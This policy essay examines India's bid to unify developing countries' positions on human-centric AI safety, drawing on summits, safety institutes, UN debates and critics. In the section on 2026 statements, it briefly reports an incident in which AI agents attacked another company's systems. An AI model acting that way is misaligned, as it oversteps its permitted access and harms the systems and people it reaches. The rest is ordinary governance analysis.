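# Whether developing countries can shape international AI governance: India, the global majority and human-centric AI safety

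## The global majority, human-centric safety and the bodies that make AI rules

International AI governance is the set of agreements, principles and institutions that states use to try to influence how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is voluntary. Ministers sign declarations at summits, international organisations publish principles, and government bodies in a few countries develop methods for testing AI models. Rich countries wrote most of the early texts. Developing countries, where most of the world's people live, helped write few of them, and many of their governments now want a larger role.

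India has put itself forward to lead the global majority. Some Indian officials and commentators argue that it should gather the positions of many states, present them jointly in negotiations, and press for an idea of AI safety centred on people. Some critics doubt that any single state can speak for so many. Others expect the rules to come from whoever owns the most advanced AI, and so from whoever controls compute, the processing power that companies need to train and run large models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Part of the dispute is about comparative advantage, which in economics means being able to do a task while giving up less other work than a partner would. A country may have it even if the partner is better at everything, so a state with no leading model of its own might still be a sensible place to do some of the testing.

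### Who belongs to the global majority

Rosemary Campbell-Stephens dates the phrase "global majority" to work on training school leaders in London between 2003 and 2011, in a remark quoted in *The myth of the global majority* (2024), a Spectator Australia column hostile to the term. The phrase referred to people whom British officials had called ethnic minorities, and in AI policy it now also refers to countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have cast as ethnic minorities. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, also uses the term and counts India among these countries.

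"Global South", a term diplomats still use freely, covers roughly the same countries as "global majority". It traditionally includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. That list comes from *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 scholars and practitioners about the label. Many of them thought it implied that the countries concerned are all alike, and behind. Some used it anyway because Western funders and readers recognise it. Others preferred "Majority World", which emphasises numbers and strength, though Radiya-Dixit and Christin point out that this term also groups very different countries together and recommend naming the specific region or country. The interviewees worked mainly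 in universities and nonprofits, so the study is better evidence about researchers than about foreign ministries.

China is hard to classify. It is on the traditional list, and its government insists that it is a member. According to Levin, in *China Will Always Be a Developing Country*, the foreign minister Wang Yi first used the term "Global South" in July 2023, some months after India had held its first Voice of Global South Summit without inviting Beijing. Wang defined the group by its independence and its history of fighting colonialism, so China would still belong however rich it became. India has not accepted China's claim to membership. The Asian Age's *China not invited to Voice of Global South Summit* reports that after India's third summit, in which 123 countries took part, the foreign minister S. Jaishankar confirmed that China had again not been invited. In *One Label, Two Languages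 and Three Fronts* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Xue Gong argues that Beijing uses the label to express solidarity, while most other members use it to bargain, including with China.

The term "global majority" also leaves unclear whether China belongs. China fits geographically, but Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception to the rule that the computing resources, data and expertise for AI are concentrated in the West, and they list China's Baidu with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms that set standards in practice. Including China gives the group one of the two leading AI powers, and a state that founded its own AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai, in 2026. India's claim to lead looks considerably stronger if China is excluded, because the group then contains neither of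 the two powers.

### How "human-centric" spread

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised to promote "human-centric AI" at their summit in Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018. The term then spread through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly wealthy democracies, whose members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls in its preamble for policy that promotes "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" and, in the same clause, preserves economic incentives to innovate. The second of its five principles was originally headed "human-centred values and fairness". In 2024 ministers gave it a longer heading that names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, but kept the older phrase in the text below.

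Japan then took the idea to the G20, the forum of the largest economies, which it chaired that year. The ministerial statement of the G20 (2019), agreed in Tsukuba in June, has a section on human-centred AI and an annex of non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's. The ministers linked human-centred AI to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's plan to achieve economic growth and solve social problems by joining the physical and virtual worlds more closely. They were concerned about changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethics and new digital divides, and they asked for special attention to developing countries. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit later that month. Because the G20 includes China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, the phrase "human-centred AI" was from then on shared by governments that disagree widely about rights.

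In July 2024 the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy which, as Okolo and Raji describe it, rests on people-centric principles and on African values such as *ubuntu*. The harms it covers include electronic waste, biased systems, unemployment and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. That September, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. In it they promise a human-centric approach to emerging technologies throughout their life cycle, with human oversight. The UN's advisory body on AI partly inspired the compact, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025).

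Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented India's version on 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. Modi called it MANAV, a word that "means human", as the post reproduced in the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) explains. It is also an acronym. The Press Information Bureau's *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), the government's account of the speech, sets out five pillars:

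- **M**oral and ethical systems: fairness, transparency and human oversight in the design and use of AI.
- **A**ccountable governance: transparent rules and clear institutional responsibility. The government cites the IndiaAI Mission here, its national AI programme, with a budget above ₹10,300 crore (a little over $1 billion).
- **N**ational sovereignty: control over data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, with Indian chips and Indian models.
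- **A**ccessible and inclusive AI: cheap shared computing for startups and researchers, and services that run on digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange such as Aadhaar and UPI.
- **V**alid and legitimate systems: AI that is lawful and verifiable, with deepfakes as the leading worry. The mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which houses its safety work, supports projects on bias, privacy, auditing and risk assessment.

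The third pillar has no counterpart among the OECD's five principles. China's usage is even further from the OECD's. In a September 2025 statement on AI at the UN Security Council, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a "people-centered approach" means that all countries share in the benefits of AI and use it to drive their own development. The same expression names one of the five core concepts in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on world order in general from China's State Council Information Office. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* also describes the vision of Switzerland, which hosts the next AI summit, as "human-centred".

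The OECD's members associate "human-centric" with individual rights and open markets, China with the development of nations, the African Union with culture and environment as well as rights, and India with a mixture that includes state control of data. A government that calls for human-centric AI could therefore mean any of these. Given the term's origin, using it is not a distinctively developing-country position either. If India's proposal has content of its own, it lies in the harms India wants AI tested for and the rules it wants adopted.

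### Two meanings of safety

Human-centric AI safety, a more specific term than "human-centric" alone, judges a system by its effects on people, including bias, exclusion, lost work, surveillance and loss of privacy. Suppose a provincial government uses an AI model trained mostly on records from cities to decide which families qualify for food rations. A tester with this idea of safety would check how often the model rejects rural families who qualify, whether it does worse in some languages, and whether families can appeal.

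Frontier AI safety is work on the most capable models' severe risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. For example, testers try to find out, ideally before a powerful new model is released, whether it could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The result matters even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

The ration model might be small and old. Its danger depends on where and on whom officials use it, and a tester needs local records and knowledge of local languages to find the fault. The pathogen test concerns what a model can do wherever it is used, and the tester needs specialist knowledge, substantial compute and the developer's cooperation. The two kinds of risk overlap, since a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital belongs under both headings.

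### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and develops methods for measuring their risks. It usually has no power to regulate, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. It depends on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. Staff write test questions and simulated tasks, run models through them, try to break the models' safeguards and report their findings to governments, developers and sometimes the public.

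Britain, the United States and Singapore set up their AI safety institutes differently. The British government launched its institute in November 2023 from a taskforce it had given £100 million, and hired its own technical researchers to test frontier models from inside a ministry. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US government placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes measurement standards. The American institute worked on guidelines with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Singapore gave the task to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. The Singaporean arrangement is the easiest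 for a government with little money to copy, although a university centre has less standing than a ministry when it asks a foreign company for an unreleased model.

These bodies began to work together after the Seoul summit, where governments issued a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes as building on that statement, convened in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Before that meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised the members to choose urgent work that benefits from collaboration, such as agreeing on safety practices for AI companies. The network's founding mission statement, published in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International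 Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists research and testing among four priorities and includes the hope that countries "at all stages of development" will share in the benefits of AI.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time as the renaming. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,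 South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only one that is not a high-income economy. The list does not include China or India, although India announced its own institute in January 2025.

### The summits

Heads of government, ministers and companies also meet at a separate series of summits. The host of each summit picks its theme. The descriptions of the first four summits below are based on Digital Watch's.

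- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.** AI Safety Summit: existential risk.
- **21–22 May 2024, Seoul.** AI Seoul Summit: innovation and security.
- **10–11 February 2025, Paris.** AI Action Summit: economic and societal impact.
- **16–20 February 2026, New Delhi.** India AI Impact Summit: development and inclusion.
- **21–22 June 2027, Geneva.** Geneva AI Summit, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

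### Which states take part

The most cited measure of exclusion from AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The report counts the states party to each of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Seven states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

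| UN regional group | States party to none of the seven | States in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The count dates from 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits, and depends on which initiatives were chosen. Only the G7's seven members could be party to a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have been in all seven initiatives. The count excludes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, although nearly every state has a seat in those bodies. It also doesn't treat countries as participants through their membership of the African Union, which has its own place in the G20. The figure of 118 is harder to attribute to the choice of initiatives, since several of the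 seven were open to states outside the rich world and the regional pattern is so lopsided. Even so, it measures only formal participation, and a state can sign a declaration without having influenced its text.

India is not one of the 118. It belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration, so it was already part of forums that most of the states it hopes to speak for had not joined.

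## The case for India as a unifying voice

On 2 December 2024 The Hindu, an English-language Indian daily, published an opinion article titled "What India's AI Safety Institute could do". That October India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) had met experts to discuss setting up a safety institute under the IndiaAI Mission, and the article proposed a diplomatic use for it. Three companies that coach candidates for India's civil-service examination summarised the argument. According to IAS Score's *What India's AI Safety Institute could do* (2024), India's leadership of the G20 and of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an alliance of mostly rich governments, gave it the potential to unify the global majority's concerns, especially about human-centric safety. StudyIQ's summary uses the phrase "unifying voice". In Gokulam Seek IAS's *What India's AI Safety Institute could do*, India would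 represent the global majority's perspective. The claim about unifying is easier to defend than the claim about representing, although unifying is harder to do because India would have to find out what other governments want before it spoke for them.

The institute would do research, testing and standardisation, but would not make or enforce rules. At home, according to StudyIQ, it would cover bias, discrimination, gender, social exclusion, labour markets, data privacy and surveillance. Abroad, it would join the network of institutes that grew out of the Bletchley summit. A MeitY advisory from March 2024 helps explain why the article would keep the institute away from regulation. The advisory suggested that companies should need government approval before releasing experimental AI systems to the public. It had little technical evidence behind it, and critics doubted that officials could judge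 whether a new system was safe. A separate institute could supply such evidence, and companies might tell it things they would not tell a regulator.

The argument has four premises:

1. Developing countries share interests in AI that the present rule-makers neglect.
2. A joint position carries more weight in negotiations than many separate ones.
3. India has the standing to assemble that position.
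4. An AI safety institute would give India the technical authority to defend it.

The arguments from shared interests and strength of numbers would equally support a coalition led by Brazil or the African Union. Only the claim about standing is specific to India. A good institute might be useful to other countries even if none of them accepted India as a spokesman.

### Shared interests and joint positions

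The premise about shared interests requires that existing forums neglect what developing countries want, and that those countries want enough of the same things. The evidence of neglect is fairly good. Besides the UN's count of 118 states outside seven prominent initiatives, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, notes that most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to the OECD's AI principles. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, described the same gap in safety work when a Global South network for trustworthy AI launched at the New Delhi summit. According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Towards a Safer South* (2026), she said that governments and companies are rapidly putting AI into critical services in places with weak institutions and deep inequality, while organisations from those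 places remain underrepresented.

Access to compute is one interest that rich countries gave less attention. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reports that negotiators of GPAI's December 2023 declaration thought it at least as important as safety and risk, which they saw as the main focus of Britain and the United States. Rudra Chaudhuri was then the director of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi.

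It is less clear that developing countries agree with each other. In *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, also written for Carnegie India, Sharma and Ramann (2023) found "common threads" in two problems, poor infrastructure and models built on data from the Global North. They added that misuse can increase where data protection and AI policies are weak. Vijayakumar, a consultant at RIS, a think tank attached to India's foreign ministry, compared the AI policies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mauritius, Thailand and Qatar. Vijayakumar found that the nine share ethical principles but interpret them differently, and concluded that backing an India-led model centred on development may serve the Global South best.

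Nine policies are weak evidence for that conclusion. Mauritius is the only African country represented, and Qatar is one of the richest countries in the world. Governments can also easily agree on ethical principles, because hardly any would publicly oppose fairness. It would be much stronger evidence if they agreed on contested questions, such as whether a company must let outsiders test a model before a public agency buys it, and who should pay for the test.

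The case for a joint position is easier to make. Developing countries hold a large majority in the UN General Assembly, so they can win votes there by voting together. Where negotiators work by consensus, a group can hold up a text that no small state would dare to block alone. A foreign ministry with only two diplomats covering technology cannot read every draft, but it can rely on a partner that does. Companies also have more reason to meet a demand from forty markets than from one. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a government page about a session at the New Delhi summit, says that developing economies could stop being "rule-takers" through collective action.

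India can act as a unifying voice only if the group stays together. Suppose forty governments ask AI companies to publish error rates for every official language in which they sell to public agencies. One company offers five of the governments free computing time, and they drop the demand. The other thirty-five now have less bargaining power, and some of them will wait for an offer of their own. India would have to offer them something better or retreat to wording that all forty can accept, which would probably require less of the company. To keep the group together, India therefore needs resources as well as diplomats, or at least a demand that members value more than the side deals they are likely to get.

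### India's diplomatic record

India can serve as a unifying voice only if developing countries trust it to represent their positions faithfully and powerful governments have a reason to listen.

Supporters of India's case usually begin with the G20, which India chaired from December 2022 to November 2023. In The Tribune's *Have consistently advocated for global AI governance, demonstrated through G20 presidency*, Jaishankar, the foreign minister, cites the presidency as evidence of India's consistent advocacy. Diplomatist's *Responsible AI Global Governance* emphasises the G20 framework on digital public infrastructure from that year. It argues that countries which build on such systems can adopt AI without depending on proprietary Western products or accepting the surveillance that comes with authoritarian ones. The best evidence from the presidency is the G20's admission of the African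 Union as a permanent member at the New Delhi summit in September 2023, although this was unrelated to AI. African governments had wanted the seat for years, and India used its position as host to press for it. A unifying voice would have to do this kind of work on AI, where agreeing on rules that cost companies money would be harder than admitting a new member.

India also took the chair of GPAI in November 2022. According to *As new chair of the Global Partnership on AI* (Parthasarathy, 2022), the partnership had until then relied on the leadership and resources of countries such as Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chaudhuri writes that India designed its term partly to bring in experts from the Global South. In December 2023, GPAI's members unanimously adopted a declaration that mentions "equitable access to resources" and the skills and infrastructure that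 countries need to build competitive AI. So India helped get developing countries' concerns into a text that rich governments accepted. But Sharma and Ramann counted only four Global South states among the 29 members, including India. Its term as chair is therefore good evidence that rich countries will work with India, but little evidence of whether poorer countries would let it speak for them.

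The Voice of Global South summits, which India has convened since January 2023, reach far more of those countries. The third drew 123. India has also gathered a smaller group during the UN's annual high-level week. In September 2025 Jaishankar gave this group a list of proposals that included discussing the promise of new technologies, "especially AI" (Jaishankar, 2025, *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar at High Level Meeting*). These meetings let India hear what other governments want, which is necessary for unifying their positions. But attending requires very little of a government, and it doesn't authorise India to negotiate on that government's behalf.

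India's last credential is that it works with powers that distrust each other. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, whose leaders met in Delaware in September 2024 to plan joint projects in the Indo-Pacific, according to PMIndia. It also belongs to BRICS with China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa and several newer members, and Jaishankar addressed that group's foreign ministers in May 2026 (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *National Statement by EAM at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026). Supporters infer that India could carry proposals between camps. *India’s opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, published by India's World, recommends a middle path between narrow, safety-centred frameworks and state control. The Centre for Communication Governance, an Indian research centre, urges the government in *Unique opportunity for India to cement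 new global model of AI governance* to seek fair access to rare earth materials without aligning itself with a dominant bloc.

India has relations with both sides, but it is not neutral. ORF, an Indian think tank, describes AI and technology as an emerging pillar of relations with the United States, and a government that values such a partnership may hesitate to support demands that American companies dislike. India is also a candidate for an elected seat on the UN Security Council. In *Address by EAM Dr S Jaishankar* (Jaishankar, 2026), the foreign minister presented India's track record to other governments and promised a world that hears the Global South "in equal measure". Being seen as the Global South's leader helps India's candidacy, so the campaign may make India work harder for its partners, or tempt it to drop their demands in exchange for votes.

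Most people who make the case for India's standing are Indian, and some work for institutions close to the government. The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, is an exception. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the New Delhi summit with "global convening power". It calls for the results of such summits to be combined with other efforts through the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The paper therefore praises India as a host but leaves the work of unifying positions to the UN.

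### A bridge or another bureaucracy

An institute could strengthen India's position in negotiations because measurements are harder to dismiss than complaints. If an Indian diplomat says that a foreign company's medical chatbot serves rural women badly, the company can call the claim anecdotal. If an institute has tested the chatbot with two thousand questions in six languages and published its method and the error rates, the company has to respond to the results, and a health ministry in Ghana or Peru can repeat the test. For the technical-authority premise to hold, the institute therefore needs competent staff, access to the models, methods that others can reproduce, and enough independence that its results don't look like trade policy. Independence could be difficult because MeitY, which would house the institute, also promotes India's AI industry.

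Carnegie India was debating the idea before The Hindu's article appeared. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) compared national approaches that June and examined whether India needed an institute. In September Chaudhuri described two camps, based on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. Chaudhuri does not say how many people were in each camp, so the essay shows which arguments were circulating but not how many people held them.

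The supporters wanted an institute on India's own terms. They thought it could encourage other Global South countries to set up theirs, keep the Global North from dominating the process, and give the government testing skills it might not have. Chaudhuri says they saw it as "a necessary bridge between the North and the South", but cautions that these categories become less tidy once national priorities compete.

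The doubters, including company representatives and policymakers, feared another bureaucracy. Several Indian ministries already had their own views on AI regulation, and companies did not want to deal with another office. Some also asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri attributes much of the scepticism to the largely mistaken belief that the existing institutes are essentially rule-making bodies.

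The Hindu's proposal addresses the fear of more regulation fairly well, because its institute would have no power over companies. It does less to address the suspicion of Western influence, since the institute would join a network that Britain and the United States had led. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* describes a discussion of the proposed body in which participants thought joining the network was essential, and some also warned against copying Western-centred approaches without adapting them. These views are compatible if India contributes its own test questions and methods instead of mostly applying tests developed elsewhere.

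Unlike either camp, Chaudhuri preferred that a leading technical university or a hub for social projects offer laboratories to people working on agriculture, water or health. This arrangement need not be called an institute. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans. They would have cheap compute and could adapt open-source language models with data from India and countries in similar circumstances. Regulation would stay with the ministries.

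This would give India another way to gain influence. A hub that Kenyan engineers find useful can spread methods and habits without Kenya agreeing that India speaks for it. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly urged India to focus the New Delhi summit on measurable improvements in public services. The disadvantage is that a hub does not negotiate. Somebody would still have to turn its work into a common demand to change what a treaty or a company's testing agreement requires.

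### What Indian officials said in 2026

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India on 7 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in Geneva open to all member states. ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) reports that he named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of responsible governance, and called the UN the appropriate platform for consensus. Singh also said that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until it had closed "glaring capacity gaps". These gaps give India a reason to act for other countries in the meantime, but they complicate the idea that India would present those countries' positions, because a government without the staff to work out what it wants from AI rules has no developed position to present. It would need help to form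 one, and whoever helped would have a good deal of influence over the result.

In September Jaishankar came closest to acting as the voice that The Hindu's article had imagined. On 22 September he chaired a meeting of "Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends" in New York, as Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) confirms. Other leaders were calling that week for common safety standards for frontier models. According to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026), Jaishankar warned that AI must not create new divides, called for human-centric governance, and wanted the participants to use their existing platforms to "highlight the concerns of the Global South". India was asking the participants to raise these concerns themselves, a more modest request than asking to represent them.

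Four days later Jaishankar promised the General Assembly that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, and warned that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect" (Webindia123, *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA*, 2026). But when he described the Global South's predicament, he spoke mostly about shortages of food, fuel, fertiliser and finance. Many governments there would probably have ranked their problems the same way, which limits how much effort they will put into a common position on AI.

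At a trade conference in New Delhi on 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, made the most pointed demand for India to be included. The United States and China had just agreed to open a channel on AI safety incidents, and Shrivastava objected to the two powers settling safety regulations by themselves. He said that India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries must take part in the consultation. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports these remarks and the incidents he cited to show the need for guardrails: Anthropic's release of its tightly restricted model Mythos, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

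"One of the leaders" is a smaller claim than "unifying voice", and it fits the evidence better. The 2024 argument centres on bias and exclusion, but Shrivastava based the demand for a seat on the behaviour of frontier systems. A week earlier, analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) had said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India. The officials may be asking for a say on both kinds of risk. If so, India needs more than a human-centric agenda, because it will have to contribute to discussions of models that it has not built and may not be able to inspect.

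Indian commentators grew impatient. *The door is open* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion piece of 18 September, urged the government to set an example of inclusive AI governance for emerging economies. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), published in the same newspaper on 1 October, warned that if India waited, others would define safety for the developing world and India would "inherit their answers". Nearly two years after The Hindu's article, the argument for an institute still relied on what it could do for India.

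### National choice and a common voice

Jaishankar told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system" with its own models and its own plans for using them, a principle that seems to work against a unifying voice. Prokerala's news agency report *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) presents national choice as central to India's approach. But at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi had asked for technology that is "global rather than merely national", as quoted in AI Spectrum India's *PM Modi calls for global AI compact, human-centric tech at G20 summit*. In September 2025, Jaishankar had made both claims in one speech, saying that India would keep its "freedom of choice" and remain a "voice for the Global South", according to NewsX's *Bharat will always maintain its freedom of choice* (2025).

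There is no contradiction if national choice is what the group demands. Governments that agree on little else can jointly ask for affordable compute, training for their officials, a seat in negotiations and freedom from rules that others wrote. India could present these demands without telling any government how to run its AI systems. The list would be popular but limited because its supporters would be asking for resources and room to act while committing to almost nothing.

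Human-centric safety requires more than respect for national choice, since it also covers harms such as surveillance. When a foreign company's model fails speakers of Hausa or Quechua, the two principles are compatible, since the affected government wants the fault corrected and has the right to refuse the product. But a government may also cause the harm itself. If a state uses face recognition to identify people at a protest and calls this a national priority, a country speaking for human-centric safety should object. A country speaking only for each nation's right to shape its own AI has no grounds to object, and it has a strong reason to stay quiet if it needs that state's support in the coalition.

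The prime minister of Belize pointed out in the same UN debate that some risks also cross borders whatever a government chooses at home (Prokerala, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026). If criminals use a model hosted in one country to attack hospitals in others, those countries cannot treat it as the host's own affair.

India could reduce the conflict by separating measurement from judgement. Many countries could agree on how to test a model that allocates food rations, including how to sample rural families and count wrongful refusals. Each government would then decide how many errors to tolerate. An institute without regulatory power could handle the measurement, and no country would have to accept India's rules or China's. Publishing the results would still put some pressure on governments, because citizens and opposition parties could compare their country's error rate with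 a neighbour's. This role is narrower than speaking for the global majority, and it works only if governments that insist on setting their own limits are also willing to publish how their systems perform.

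## The case that no single state can speak for the global majority

Critics of an Indian lead raise two objections that better diplomacy would not remove. First, they argue that developing countries want different things from AI governance, so anyone who spoke for all of them would have to misrepresent some. Second, they argue that governments do not represent the people whom AI systems affect, so even governments that all agreed might leave out the harms that human-centric safety is supposed to cover.

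### Four kinds of developing country

The most detailed argument that the Global South is divided comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, place countries on two scales: what they are able to do about AI, and what they want from its governance. For ability they use figures such as internet access, data-centre counts and published rankings of government readiness. For aims they read national strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. Four types result:

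- Development-first countries include most members of the African Union, such as Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana. They have little infrastructure and want AI mainly for farming, health and schools.
- Rule-balancing countries are the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. They prefer voluntary regional guidelines, because a binding rule would probably break down in the weakest member states.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Egypt. They have large markets, money or diplomatic weight, and want rules and industries of their own.
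- External-embedding countries include the Pacific island and Caribbean states and some small Latin American economies. They mostly adopt templates from the European Union, UNESCO or regional bodies.

These types of country differ widely. India has about 296 data centres and Rwanda has three. About 65% of Indians use the internet, compared with 32% of Rwandans.

Cai and Guan trace the divisions to four asymmetries in the world's AI system. The first is in infrastructure. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total, so many governments depend on foreign cloud services. Some must first secure reliable electricity. Capital and models are also concentrated. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025, and a country with some industry of its own has bargaining power with American firms that a country with none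 lacks.

The third asymmetry is in regulation. The EU spreads its rules through market access, the United States through cloud platforms and chip export controls, and China through cheap infrastructure and open models. A government with capable regulators can combine parts of all three approaches, while one without them tends to copy a single approach whole. The last asymmetry is in multilateral influence. Developing countries have the most say in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements. India can work through the G20, BRICS and the UN, whereas Fiji relies mainly on the Pacific Islands Forum.

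Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will become an organised "third pole" in the near term, because its members differ too much in ability, depend on different foreign suppliers, and disagree about what governance is for. They expect looser cooperation on single issues such as affordable compute and data in local languages. They write that India, Brazil and the two Gulf states can argue for poorer countries but are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests", because these states are also competing for industry and regional influence.

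This conclusion is convenient for Beijing. A Global South that cannot organise itself, and cannot quite trust India, has more reason to join a Chinese-founded body such as WAICO. Cai and Guan wrote for a forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference and describe China's initiatives warmly. They class China as an outside power, like the United States and the EU, so they question whether India and Brazil are faithful agents but not whether China is. But they also warn about dependence on Chinese technology, and they acknowledge that they examined about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, used figures from different years and relied partly on judgement in their classifications. Their doubt about a single bloc therefore needs other evidence, and governments supplied a good deal of it two months later.

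### What governments asked for in September 2026

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that month, whereas five had done so four years earlier (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Reuters, carried by Dunya News, 2026). The subject had become urgent after several safety breaches at AI companies. On 21 September Finland and Norway, with the initial support of 22 leaders, launched an appeal for control of frontier models, including independent evaluation and tests before release.

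*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. The table draws on that collection, and on Prokerala for Malaysia.

| Government | What it wanted | Position on slowing or regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Tax incentives, and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents | Against regulating in advance |
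| Barbados | A chance for every state to shape the rules | For shared rules |
| DR Congo | A capacity-building fund and a part in setting standards | For the UN's dialogue on AI |
| Malaysia | Partnership in innovation, and fair sharing of data centres' costs in water, energy and land | Warned of large risks |
| Nigeria | Foreign partners for its young technologists | Against "paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Human control of AI, and access to the technology | Open to slowing frontier AI, on conditions |
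| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of its minerals at home | For rules that Africa helps write |
| Türkiye | A common legal framework | For a UN convention, soon |

Most of the requests in the middle column are for a seat, access or skills. Barbados and South Africa asked for a seat. DR Congo asked for one too, along with money for training and institutions. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of other people's technology. Malaysia's foreign minister complained similarly about becoming a destination for data centres while others made the decisions. Bangladesh, which is not in the table, asked for skills, technology transfer and affordable access. Governments can support each other's requests of this kind fairly easily, but this becomes harder when a limited fund has to be divided.

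The positions in the right-hand column are harder to reconcile. President Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted countries to move faster towards a UN convention, while President Milei of Argentina argued that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. No single spokesman could represent both positions, and wording vague enough for both presidents to sign would not require companies to do anything.

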